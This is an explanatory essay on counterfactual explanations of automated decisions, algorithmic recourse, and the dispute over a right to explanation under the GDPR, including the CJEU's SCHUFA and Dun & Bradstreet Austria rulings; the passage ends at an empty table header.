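A lender can explain a rejection without describing how its model works internally by giving the applicant a counterfactual explanation, such as "If you had owed £3,000 less, we would have approved your loan." In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017; published in a law journal in 2018), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed that companies give such explanations for automated decisions, favourable or not, to anyone who asks.

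Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell propose that an explanation should do three things for the person affected: help her understand why she got the decision, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what she could change to get a better result next time. They argue that none of these aims requires her to understand the model's internal logic. A counterfactual also reveals little about the model, so a company that wants to protect its trade secrets has less reason to withhold one.

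### A reason for a belief

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell define a counterfactual explanation in two parts. The first gives the values of certain variables as the reason for a score p. The second gives other values for those variables that would have led to a score p′ if everything else had stayed the same. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because she earned £30,000, and that it would have lent to her if she had earned £45,000.

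The idea comes from a debate about what it means to know something. Robert Nozick and other philosophers have proposed a *sensitivity* condition, under which S knows that p only if S would not believe p if p were false. Someone who thinks a shop is open because she can see customers inside meets this condition, since she would not think so if it were closed, but someone who assumes that shops are always open does not. Wachter and colleagues adapt the condition to explain beliefs, using a second proposition, *q*. If S would not believe p if q were false, then q explains why S believes p.

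This removes the link between the belief and the truth. As they point out, someone may trust a person because she is a Capricorn, and her star sign explains that trust even though it is a bad reason. If a lender's model also favored Capricorns, a counterfactual could reveal this. But the counterfactual would describe only the model, so it could not show whether Capricorns repay their loans.

A counterfactual is exact at the one point it describes, unlike an approximation. Wachter and colleagues illustrate this with an invented model that has one input and a very wavy curve of scores. Someone wants to know how to get a score below −10. The straight line that matches the curve at her current position predicts −10 at an input of −2.5, but the real score there is 91.5. A counterfactual search correctly returns an input of 2.15.

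### Finding the smallest change

Many changed applications would get B her loan, including one in which she earns a million pounds. Wachter and colleagues look for the one closest to her real application. Training a model means holding the data fixed and adjusting the weights, and their search does the opposite. It holds the weights fixed and adjusts the data to solve

min over x′, max over λ, of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

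Here f is the model, x the real application, x′ the altered one, y′ the desired score and d the distance between the two applications. The first term penalises missing the desired score, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The program finds the best x′ for one value of λ, increases λ, and repeats until the score is close enough to y′. Since it can get stuck on an x′ that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, it runs several times from random starting points. The different results can also serve as alternative explanations.

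The search uses the model's gradients, so the lender running it normally needs access to the model, even though the applicant does not see inside it.

To measure distance, the program has to compare pounds with years and numbers of debts. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's *median absolute deviation* (MAD) and adding up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

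The MAD is the median distance from the median. If five applicants earn £20,000, £25,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £90,000, the median is £30,000. Their distances from it are £10,000, £5,000, £0, £10,000 and £60,000, so the MAD is £10,000. If the highest earner made ten times as much, the MAD would stay the same, but the standard deviation would be much larger.

Take a lender that approves anyone whose income in thousands of pounds, minus five times their number of debts, is at least 25. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and four debts has a score of 10. She could reach 25 by earning £45,000 or by cutting her debts to one. Suppose the MAD of income is 10 (in thousands of pounds):

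| MAD of debts | Distance if income rises to £45,000 | Distance if debts fall to 1 | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15/10 = 1.5 | 3/1 = 3 | income |
| 4 | 15/10 = 1.5 | 3/4 = 0.75 | debts |

The applicant and the lender's rule are the same in both rows. The explanation changes because *other people's* debts vary more in the second row. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object that this makes the scale somewhat arbitrary for the person who has to act on it. One lender's data might equate a year in the job with £5,000 of income, and a competitor's with £10,000, although the applicant would need to make the same effort. This is a fair criticism of the MAD as a measure of effort, though Wachter and colleagues offer the MAD only as a first choice that others should refine for each task.

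Adding up absolute changes also tends to give short explanations, because the program changes only the feature that can reverse the decision with the smallest change relative to its MAD. Squaring the changes first would spread them across features. With MADs of 10 and 1, the closest approved application would have £12,000 more income and 0.6 fewer debts. This explanation is longer, and an applicant couldn't follow it exactly because the number of debts can only change by whole numbers.

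A counterfactual for an image can be useless as an explanation when the change is spread across many pixels. Computer scientists had already used similar searches to fool image classifiers, by finding the smallest change to a picture that alters its label. The change is often too faint for a person to see. It is a valid counterfactual, but nobody would learn anything from a list of slightly altered pixels. Wachter and colleagues accept that counterfactuals are not yet reliable explanations for such data, because the altered picture may be close to the original but impossible in reality.

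### Law students and diabetes patients

Wachter and colleagues tried their method on a small neural network, with under a thousand weights, that predicted law students' first-year grades. Its inputs were a student's race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score. For each of five students, the program looked for the closest change that would give a predicted grade of 0, the average. They compared a plain squared distance with the MAD distance:

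| Student | Predicted grade | Real average / exam | Squared distance | MAD distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (white) | 0.17 | 3.1 / 39.0 | 1.5 / 38.4 | 3.1 / 34.0 |
| 2 (white) | 0.54 | 3.7 / 48.0 | −1.6 / 45.9 | 3.7 / 32.4 |
| 3 (black) | −0.77 | 3.3 / 28.0 | 5.3 / 28.9, white | 3.3 / 33.5, white |
| 4 (black) | −0.83 | 2.4 / 28.5 | 4.8 / 29.4, white | 2.4 / 35.8, white |
| 5 (white) | −0.57 | 2.7 / 18.3 | 8.4 / 20.6 | 2.7 / 34.9 |

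Grade-point averages usually run from 0 to 4, so −1.6 and 8.4 are impossible. The plain distance produced them because it gave one grade point the same weight as one exam point. With the MAD distance, the averages stayed the same and only the exam scores and race changed.

The data recorded race as 0 for white and 1 for black, but the program at first produced values such as 0.3 and −1.0. When the researchers allowed only 0 or 1, the program changed both black students' race to white. Any change adds to the distance, so the program would not have changed their race unless doing so helped them reach the average. This is good evidence that the network treated black students worse.

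A second network predicted the risk of diabetes in women of Pima heritage from eight measurements. The program searched for changes to these measurements that would give a risk of 0.5, keeping every value within the range of the training data. One woman would have had a score of 0.51 if her insulin level had been 154.3. Another would have had that score if her glucose level had been 158.3 and her insulin level 160.5.

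These experiments show that a computer can find short counterfactuals for small networks. They did not test whether the students or patients would have understood those counterfactuals.

### What readers make of them

Later user studies give counterfactuals mixed support. In a loan task in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants understood counterfactual explanations significantly less well than feature-importance explanations. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared four groups, which received no explanation, importance scores, counterfactuals with a single value, or counterfactuals with a range of values. Only the group given ranges did significantly better on understanding the model and on trust than the group given no explanation.

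A range has an advantage in a case like B's. She would probably conclude from "two more years in your job and we would have approved you" that the lender rewards long service. If the lender instead told her that it refuses people with her finances who have spent five to eight years in a job, she would see that something was odd.

The change that a program calculates to be smallest is also not always the one people prefer. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), the counterfactuals that 20 online workers preferred matched those selected by distance measures in only 64% of cases. After a second study, with 41 people in realistic credit scenarios, the researchers built a model of how users choose, which predicted their preferences with 84% accuracy. Asking people what they find difficult can apparently improve distance measures based on the training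 data a good deal.

### Using a counterfactual to contest a decision

Companies may hold thousands of records about a person, and she can't check them all. Wachter and colleagues argue that she can use a counterfactual to work out which ones to check. If a lender gives low income as the reason for refusing her a loan and has recorded her income wrongly, she can challenge the decision without knowing how the model works.

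This works only if the counterfactual includes the record that is wrong. Suppose the lender's file lists four debts for the applicant, but she has only one. That mistake alone caused the refusal, since her correct score is 25. With a MAD of 1 for debts, the lender would still tell her that she needed to earn £45,000. She would check her income, find that the lender had it right, and give up. With a MAD of 4, the lender would mention the four debts and she would spot the mistake immediately.

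The two aims therefore need different measures of distance. Someone looking for mistakes wants to know which records are most likely to be wrong, while someone planning to reapply wants to know which changes take the least effort. Wachter and colleagues defend treating features as independent partly because errors in data are often independent, but that argument supports doing so only when the aim is to find mistakes.

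Discrimination causes a similar problem. Suppose the lender also adds 15 points for men. A woman with £30,000 and four debts would have got the loan as a man, but the lender could truthfully tell her that she needed £15,000 more income. Wachter and colleagues concede that although a counterfactual that changes a protected attribute such as race is evidence that the model uses it, one that leaves the attribute unchanged doesn't show whether the model uses it. The counterfactuals for the three white students left their race unchanged even though the network used race. For systematic bias, Wachter and colleagues recommend large-scale statistical analysis over explanations of single decisions.

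Barocas and colleagues add that explanations built around what is easiest to change may mislead people into thinking the outcome was under their control. If lenders leave sex and race out of their explanations because applicants can't change them, the advice is more practical, but it will never reveal discrimination. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) consider how far counterfactuals help people detect various ways decisions can go wrong, and propose changes that would make counterfactuals better suited to contesting decisions.

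Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several different counterfactuals. The woman with the wrong file would then hear about her debts as well as her income. But this also reveals more of the model. Anyone who knew that her lender used a linear rule with two features could work out the whole rule from two counterfactuals, because an income of £45,000 with four debts and one of £30,000 with one debt are two points on the straight line between approval and refusal. Working out a large model would take far more counterfactuals, but Barocas and colleagues doubt that companies worried about copying and gaming would let people explore their models freely. Wachter and colleagues propose limiting the number of counterfactuals and letting trusted auditors request them.

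If the number of explanations is limited, somebody has to choose which to send. Bordt and colleagues found more than a hundred for each loan applicant. Barocas and colleagues point out that a lender might explain how to qualify for a loan at the interest rate that earns it the most. The applicant might then never learn that a cheaper loan was possible. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) defines cherry-picking as disclosing one explanation while withholding others that would be better by an agreed criterion, and studies when an outside auditor could detect it. By that definition, nobody can accuse a lender of cherry-picking until there is an agreed criterion, which is a good reason to make lenders state theirs in advance. Barocas and colleagues want the law to require companies at least to disclose how they generate their explanations.

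### Advice that people can follow

"Three fewer years in your job" is a true counterfactual for B, but she can't go back in time. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define *recourse* as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering inputs that are within her control. They look for the cheapest action a that satisfies

f(x + a) = +1, with a in A(x)

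where +1 is the desired decision and A(x) is the set of actions open to a person with features x. The set excludes becoming younger or owning half a credit card.

They correctly criticize Wachter and colleagues for having no such restriction. But they are wrong to say that the earlier method considers only differences between people in the training data. The search generates its own cases, including one with a grade-point average of 8.4, which no real student had.

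For linear models, Ustun and colleagues can either find the easiest change that would reverse a decision or prove that no such change exists, which a failed search for a counterfactual can't do. This lets them check a model before anyone uses it. They trained several models to predict credit-card default from data on 30,000 people, varying a setting that makes a model use fewer features. The error rate hardly changed, but approval became harder to obtain as the setting increased. At the low setting, everyone had some way to get approved, and the median person had to shift at least one feature by 20 percentiles or more. At the high setting, that figure rose to 39 percentiles, and some people had no way to get approved. The main obstacle was a feature that recorded whether a person had *ever* defaulted. Replacing it with one for recent defaults would give those people a way to get approved.

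In another experiment, they left everyone under 35 out of the training data. The median young adult then had to shift a feature by 66 percentiles, compared with 14 under a model trained on all ages.

Restricting the actions doesn't guarantee sensible advice. One list of changes that would get a 28-year-old approved included one more payment made 60 to 89 days late. The program could not identify this as bad advice, because the model counted another late payment in the applicant's favor.

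A more basic difficulty is that what a person does to change one feature can also change others. Barocas and colleagues give the example of an applicant whose lender tells him to earn more. If he takes a better-paid job, his length of employment falls to zero, and the lender may refuse him again. If he waits for a raise instead, his length of employment grows, so a smaller raise may be enough.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, use a causal model to account for such side effects. In their example, a lender approves applicants whose salary plus five times their bank balance is at least $225,000. A woman with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 is $25,000 short. If only one feature changes, she needs a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to her balance, which brings her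 to exactly $225,000 ($85,000 + 5 × $28,000). By their measure, this takes about half as much effort as saving $5,000 directly.

Ignoring causes can also produce advice that fails. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, changing the features a counterfactual names is guaranteed to produce the approved application it describes only if those features don't affect the others. They also tested their causal method on 50 refused applicants from a German credit dataset. Ordinary counterfactuals required 39% more effort on average than the causal method with one type of model and 65% more with another. Following an ordinary counterfactual, one 32-year-old man would have had to wait until he was 38, whereas with the causal method he would have had to wait a year and borrow $800 less.

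These savings depend on the causal model being right, and Karimi and colleagues admit that the true one is rarely known. Wachter and colleagues had left causes out because, they argued, accurate causal models are hard to build and to explain to lay people. This is a good reason when the counterfactual is meant for checking data, a use Karimi and colleagues also accept. It is much weaker when a lender tells someone what to do, because advice that ignores side effects still makes the causal assumption that there are none.

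Even with a perfect causal model, a lender would not know which changes suit a particular person. She may be ill, have a new baby or need her current job for its health insurance. Barocas and colleagues see a paradox here, because a lender that wanted to respect her autonomy with well-chosen advice would have to pry into her life. They suggest exploring a legal duty to advise her in her best interests, like the duty a lawyer owes a client. The lender could pry less by letting her choose from several options, but it would again have to decide how much of the model to reveal.

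### When the model changes

Lenders retrain their models, so the rule may have changed by the time B has paid off £3,000. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) argue in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* that the advice itself can cause the change. They imagine an employer whose model has learned that good programmers often have a master's degree or are very active on GitHub, a website for sharing code. If the employer advises rejected applicants to be more active there, they can use a tool that posts trivial updates every day. Activity then stops predicting skill, the next model gives it no weight, and the applicants who followed the advice are rejected again.

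A degree is different because it teaches people something. König and colleagues distinguish features that cause an applicant to be qualified from those that are an effect of being qualified. Using data on college grades, they simulated applicants who followed three types of advice, then retrained the model partly on the results. The acceptance rate fell by nearly 80% for those who had followed ordinary counterfactuals or the causal advice of Karimi and colleagues, which also aims only to change the prediction. It did not fall for those advised to become better qualified by changing a cause. The researchers had deliberately made effects easier to change than causes, so a drop this large is possible but may not be typical.

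Advice to change a cause can fail too. In another invented case, 55% of applicants with a degree are qualified, so the employer accepts everyone who has one. It rejects people who have neither a degree nor any activity on GitHub, and tells them to get a degree. But these are the weakest applicants, and only about 18% of them will be qualified even after getting a degree. If they make up a fifth of the new training data, the share of qualified people among those with degrees drops to about 43%. The retrained model then rejects everyone with a degree, including those who already had one.

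*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) describes the same cycle from the company's side. Advice that changes only the prediction makes the model less accurate, so the company has to redesign it, which changes the requirements applicants must meet.

Wachter and colleagues suggested two ways to protect applicants. A company could keep using the old model for people it has already advised, or it could agree by contract to give them the result they wanted if they made the change within a set period. Barocas and colleagues credit them with arguing that the law should treat every counterfactual as a promise, but Wachter and colleagues wrote only that companies "could contractually agree" to this.

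A binding promise would solve the applicant's problem and might also improve the advice, because a lender that has to keep its word loses money if it recommends changes that don't make people more likely to repay. But a lender can promise loans only if it has enough money for everyone who qualifies, and an employer with ten vacancies can't promise jobs to a hundred rejected applicants. For such cases, *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) trains a program to predict how its own advice will change the competition, and to recommend changes that should still be enough for the applicant to be accepted after a set time. The applicant may have to do more than the nearest counterfactual requires, but has a better chance of succeeding.

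## Did Europe's data protection law create a right to explanation?

Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals partly to get round a legal dispute. In 2016 the EU had passed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data and has applied since May 2018. Many people believed that it would entitle anyone to an explanation of a decision that an algorithm had made about them. The dispute turned on a few short passages:

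| Passage | Binding? | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22(1) and (2) | yes | People have a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" with legal or similarly significant effects, unless a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or they explicitly consent. |
| Article 22(3) | yes | In cases of contract or consent, they can "at least" obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. |
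| Recital 71 | no | The safeguards should also include "an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". |
| Articles 13 and 14 | yes | An organisation that obtains personal data must disclose any such automated decision-making, "meaningful information about the logic involved", and its significance and envisaged consequences. |
| Article 15 | yes | People can request the same information themselves. |

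### The claim of 2016

The dispute began with a short paper for machine-learning researchers, *EU regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, in which Goodman and Flaxman (2016) said the GDPR would let people ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision about them. They made the legal argument in only a few sentences. The first version relied on a recital, although they noted that recitals are not law. It also quoted an "Article 11" as part of the GDPR, but the text came from a directive on police data that the EU adopted at the same time. In a revised version, they discussed the correct article, Article 22, and based the right to explanation on Articles 13 and 14.

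They were vague about what the right would give people. They wrote that an adequate explanation would at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, so that someone could find out whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan for a minority applicant. That would be a global account of the model, but the right they had announced was about a decision about one person.

### The case against

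Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), began by separating the things people might mean by an explanation. It can describe how a system works in general or why it reached a specific decision, and a company can give it before the decision (*ex ante*) or afterwards (*ex post*). Applied to the toy lender and Applicant B, their grid looks like this:

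| | How the system works | Why it made this decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Before** | The lender tells B that it will score her on income, debt and time in her job, and that a low score means refusal. | Impossible, because there is no decision yet. |
| **After** | The lender tells her the same. | The lender tells B that she scored 0.46 and how each of her three figures counted. |

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi allowed that people could predict a decision in advance if a company fully disclosed a very simple model. But they thought the public had in mind a right to have a specific decision explained after it was made, and they looked for that right in each of the relevant passages of the regulation.

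Article 22(3) applies after a decision is made, as a right to have that decision explained would, but it doesn't mention an explanation. Recital 71 does, and it would create this right if it were binding. But the EU's Court of Justice has held that a recital can help interpret a rule but "cannot in itself constitute such a rule". Wachter and colleagues think the article's list of minimum safeguards needs no interpretation. They add that regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover for violating these rights, and that punishing a company for neglecting a duty the law didn't clearly state would violate the rule of law.

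The list leaves room for other measures, because it begins with "at least" and illustrates a broader duty to take "suitable measures" to protect people. Wachter and colleagues concede that a court could one day count an explanation among those measures.

They also argue that legislators deliberately left a right to explanation out of the binding text. The European Commission's 2012 proposal contained no such right. The European Parliament then wanted to add a right to "human assessment and an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment" to the binding article. The Council, which represents the member states, suggested moving the explanation to a recital, where the negotiators eventually put it.

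The Parliament's wording is a problem for both sides. In its draft, "such assessment" meant a human's assessment. Goodman and Flaxman inserted the word "algorithmic" when they quoted the phrase. Recital 71 mentions human intervention just before the same phrase, so it may provide only for an explanation of what the human reviewer decided.

All three authors had co-written the 2016 survey of ethical concerns, which treated Recital 71 as stating a duty to explain. The 2017 paper therefore corrected their own earlier reading as well as Goodman and Flaxman's.

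Articles 13 and 14 are binding, and they require companies to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved". But companies must normally provide this information when they collect the data, or within about a month if they got the data from someone else. Wachter and colleagues infer that the information can describe only the system, because the company has not yet made the decision.

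Article 15 is harder for them, because people can request the information at any time, including after a refusal. They give three main reasons for reading it as narrowly as the other two articles. First, it uses the same words as those articles. Second, it refers to "envisaged" consequences, which makes little sense for a decision already taken, and the German version refers to *intended* ones. Third, courts and regulators had mostly read the Data Protection Directive of 1995, which the GDPR replaced, in this way.

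That directive already gave people a right to know "the logic involved" in automated decisions. In France and the UK, companies had to disclose which factors they considered but not the exact weight of each. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice let the credit agency SCHUFA keep its scoring formula, weights and comparison groups secret. German law also separately gave people a right to hear the main reasons for an unfavourable automated decision, which would have been unnecessary if the right of access already covered them. The evidence from Austria is mixed, because its data protection commission once held that people could learn the criteria and their weights, subject to trade secrets.

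Wachter and colleagues conclude that the GDPR grants only a "right to be informed" that decisions are automated and how the system works. A rejected loan applicant would learn which factors the lender considers, but not why it refused her.

### Which decisions count?

Wachter and colleagues point out that even a clear right to explanation would apply to few decisions, because Article 22 covers only those based *solely* on automated processing. The German court didn't treat SCHUFA's scores as automated decisions, because a human made the final decision on credit. The Parliament had wanted the article to cover decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automation, but the final text omits "predominantly". If an employee at B's lender clicked "confirm" on every refusal, the lender could argue that the article didn't apply.

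The effects must also be legal or "similarly significant". B has no legal right to a loan, so the refusal doesn't change her legal status. The refusal would probably still count as significant, since Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Trade secrets could further limit what she learns, though Recital 63 rules out using them to refuse all information.

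Finally, it was unclear whether Article 22 *prohibits* such decisions outside the three exceptions or merely lets people object to them. Under the second reading, a company could make them until somebody objected, and people could object only if they knew an algorithm was involved. Member states had split over the same ambiguity in the 1995 directive. Wachter and colleagues wanted a prohibition, and Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, reports that the Court of Justice now reads the article as a prohibition in principle.

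The paper makes a narrower and less hostile claim than its title suggests. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi warned that the gaps they had found could leave the GDPR "toothless", and the first of their eight recommendations was to add a right to explanation to Article 22(3). They also proposed that trusted outsiders audit automated systems, so that companies would not have to reveal trade secrets to the public.

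### The replies

In *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017), Selbst and Powles first object to the title of Wachter and colleagues' paper, which says there is no right to explanation. Wachter and colleagues classify information about how a system works as a kind of explanation, so they accept a limited right to explanation under another name. Selbst and Powles call the title irresponsible because the first company to be sued would cite it in court.

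Selbst and Powles find the right in Articles 13 to 15, which they say both earlier papers neglected. The 1995 directive promised only "knowledge" of the logic behind an automated decision, while the GDPR promises *meaningful* information about it. They think the information must be meaningful to the person affected, who usually has no technical training, and must at least enable her to use her other rights. Someone who suspects discrimination, for example, should learn enough to tell whether she has a legal claim. They don't want the law to prescribe a method of explanation, since a fixed rule might exclude useful models that people could explain in some other way.

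Selbst and Powles also criticize the grid. Most trained models, including the toy lender's, are deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same output. Anyone with a complete account of the system and the applicant's data can therefore work out the specific decision before the company announces it.

This shows that the top right-hand box is not always empty, but not that the two kinds of explanation are the same. Wachter and colleagues had already allowed for the box being filled in the case of simple models. B could calculate her score from the formulas without noticing how oddly the lender treats time in the job, and with a much larger model she couldn't do the calculation in a reasonable time. Neither side thinks the GDPR requires a complete account of the system.

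Their better argument is about incomplete accounts. B could use a list of the features a lender considers to check for wrong data, but she would learn little else from it. A statement of how much each feature matters on average might inform a typical applicant but be useless to an unusual one. B is unusual because extra years in the job count against her, though they help applicants like A. If information has to be meaningful to *her*, a general description may not be enough.

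They are also right that the argument about Article 15 is circular. Wachter and colleagues read Articles 13 and 14 narrowly because of when companies must provide the information, then apply that reading to Article 15, which has no such deadline. Their main remaining support in the text is the word "envisaged", which describes the consequences, not the logic.

Selbst and Powles are less fair when they call it "unfathomable" to claim that the GDPR protects people less than the 1995 directive did. The sentence they quote compares the GDPR with *some national laws* based on the directive, and Germany's separate right to reasons makes that claim plausible.

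Malgieri and Comandé (2017), in *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists*, prefer the term "legibility", meaning that information should be both available and comprehensible. It should cover a system's architecture and its implementation, or how the company uses it in practice. They read Articles 13 to 15 together with Article 22 and interpret the limits generously, so that the law would still cover a decision that a human merely rubber-stamps. They also recommend a "legibility test" for companies to carry out on their own systems.

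The national data protection authorities, through the Article 29 Working Party, took a position between the two camps. Under their guidelines, published in draft in October 2017 and in final form in February 2018, human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision. The guidelines also treat Article 22 as a prohibition and state that people can challenge a decision only if they fully understand how it was made and on what basis.

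On Article 15, however, the guidelines support Wachter and colleagues. Selbst and Powles admit in a footnote that the draft describes the article as a more general form of oversight, not a right to an explanation of a particular decision. The final version keeps that contrast, but says companies should give the factors they considered and their weight "on an aggregate level", in a form that helps people challenge the decision. The information should also be full enough for people to understand the reasons for the decision. These demands may conflict in B's case, because an aggregate weight for time in the job would average over applicants for whom time in the job has opposite effects.

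Writing after the guidelines had come out, Kaminski (2019) concluded in *The Right to Explanation, Explained* that the GDPR does include a right to explanation. She thought the dispute over this right had distracted people from the much larger system of accountability around it.

### Text or purpose?

Moerel and Storm (2018), in *Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, say that one camp reads the provisions very narrowly and the other reads them in context. Wachter and colleagues rely mostly on where the legislators put the word "explanation", what tense they used, and which drafts they rejected. Malgieri and Comandé rely mostly on how the provisions work together and what they are for. *Legal and Technical Feasibility of the GDPR's Quest for Explanation* also derives the right from several provisions taken together.

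Selbst and Powles claim to follow the plain text, but the text doesn't specify what the information has to be meaningful *for*. They supply the purpose themselves, which is to let people exercise their rights. They also doubt that the drafting history proves much. Negotiators made and rejected many proposals, and may have left explanation out of Article 22 because they thought Articles 13 to 15 already covered it.

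Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a right to contest a decision includes a right to know the reasons for it. The wording does not require this. Wachter and colleagues point out that British law under the old directive let people demand a new decision but gave them no way to assess the old one. But they also write that the right to contest "may be meaningless" if people cannot understand the decision, and they list this argument among the most plausible ways courts might still create a right to explanation.

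Wachter and colleagues have the better textual argument on Article 22 alone, but not on Article 15, where the case for a broader reading is stronger if the article's purpose is considered. They had named Article 15 as a possible but unlikely route to a right to explanation. In a 2021 case against the taxi app Ola, cited by Mostowy (2022), an Amsterdam court read Articles 15 and 22 together and required an explanation of the logic behind an automated decision. Loredan (2026) writes in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design* that a 2025 Court of Justice judgment "arguably confirmed" the right.

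### Would the right help?

The legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale think both sides might be arguing over the wrong remedy. In *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), they agree that the GDPR's provisions are limited, but consider it more feasible than people commonly assume to provide meaningful information about a model's logic. They worry that doing so would encourage a "transparency fallacy", in which people seem to have a remedy but gain little from it.

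In privacy law, individual rights have historically put an unreasonable burden on ordinary people. B would have to know that an algorithm had refused her, request the information, understand it, recognise that something was wrong and then pursue the lender. Most people drop out along the way. Hardly any patients appealed against UnitedHealth's refusals, although most of those who did reportedly won. Better explanations might have persuaded more patients to appeal, but they would still have had to do so individually while ill.

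A better-drafted right would remove some of the obstacles. Edwards and Veale discuss French administrative law, which covers both fully automated decisions and those that officials make with an algorithm's help. It entitles people to learn the parameters and, where appropriate, the weights that the authority applied to their case. This comes much closer to the bottom right-hand box of the grid, but the law binds only public authorities, and people still have to ask for the information.

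Edwards and Veale would keep individual rights but give more attention to measures that don't depend on them, such as impact assessments and agencies that act on users' behalf. Wachter and colleagues had similarly proposed outside audits because explanations may be too complex for lay people. The GDPR already requires an impact assessment before any processing likely to put people's rights at high risk, even if no one asks for an explanation.

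## What explanations does the law require now?

Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), both about credit scores, have settled much of the dispute over what explanations the GDPR requires. People in the EU now have a right to learn how a company used their data to reach an automated decision about them. In the United States, lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s.

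### When is a credit score a decision?

Credit agencies such as Germany's SCHUFA used to avoid the rules on solely automated decisions by arguing that they only supply a score and that the bank decides.

The argument failed in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. A bank had refused someone a loan because of a score from the credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. The CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in the law, because only the bank would have to disclose the logic, and the bank doesn't know it.

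The same reasoning should apply to a lender whose employee clicks "confirm" on every refusal. The judges did not define how strongly a lender has to rely on a score, though in this case a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. They sent the case back to a court in Wiesbaden. According to the legal consultancy Michalsons, that court had to decide whether German law could exempt credit scoring from the general ban on such decisions.

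### A phone contract for €10 a month

The SCHUFA judgment left open what a company has to tell people. The CJEU answered that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet (D&B) had rated her not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. D&B went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything it had not already told her. It had told her little about the calculation except that certain socio-demographic data had "equal weighting". In October 2019 a federal court ruled against D&B. The company still disclosed nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that D&B had done enough.

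CK then challenged the city's decision. The Vienna court asked an expert what D&B owed her, and the expert listed four things:

- the personal data that went into each factor
- the mathematical formula
- the value D&B gave her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, as an age band would

To let CK check all this, the expert also wanted D&B to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. CK had good reason to check, because the information D&B had sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good, which did not fit D&B's advice to the phone company.

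### What the company has to explain

The Vienna court asked the CJEU what Article 15 of the GDPR means by "meaningful information about the logic involved". The judges first compared the article's language versions. Some call for useful information and others for important information, while the English and German words can mean both intelligible and valuable. The judges decided that all these meanings apply together.

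The CJEU reasoned that people's right to contest automated decisions cannot fully protect them unless they first understand the reasons for those decisions. It therefore concluded that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the decision-making mechanism works and of the result it produced.

The company must therefore explain to the person, concisely and in plain language, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to tell which of her data the company used. The company cannot use its system's complexity as an excuse.

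Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The toy lender could not meet its duty by sending Applicant B its three equations. The Vienna expert's list has a further weakness that the judgment does not discuss. It suits a scorecard in which each factor earns its own points, but B's seven years in her job have no fixed value in the toy network because their effect depends on her income and debt.

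The judges suggested that, in a case like CK's, a national court could accept a simpler explanation as sufficient, in which the company tells her how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is very close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed. But the judges offered it as only one acceptable answer and did not specify how many counterfactuals a company must give or who chooses them.

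The word "actually" could cause problems for companies that explain their models with LIME or SHAP, because a linear model fitted to a black box is not the procedure they applied. The CJEU did not discuss such methods, and a national court might accept one that it considered accurate enough. Still, someone in CK's position can now use the 2019 criticism of approximations as a legal argument.

Proving that an explanation is false would be harder. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be full enough for CK to verify it. The CJEU set out what D&B must explain, but did not give her a separate right to the means of checking that explanation. D&B must, however, explain any difference between the profile it showed CK and the one that led to the refusal.

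### Trade secrets and other people's data

A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data can no longer simply refuse to explain. It must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

Austrian law normally denied people access when it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU ruled this out because a member state cannot decide in advance whether access or trade secrecy prevails.

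This procedure would have helped in a case like Houston's, where a teacher could not check her score without seeing the test results of other teachers' pupils. A judge could look at those results instead. But the judge would probably need an expert, as the Vienna court did, and the person affected would have to trust their findings.

### What is left of the 2017 reading?

The two judgments reject the central legal conclusion of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi's 2017 paper but leave several of its other claims intact:

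| Claim in 2017 | Position now |
|---|---|
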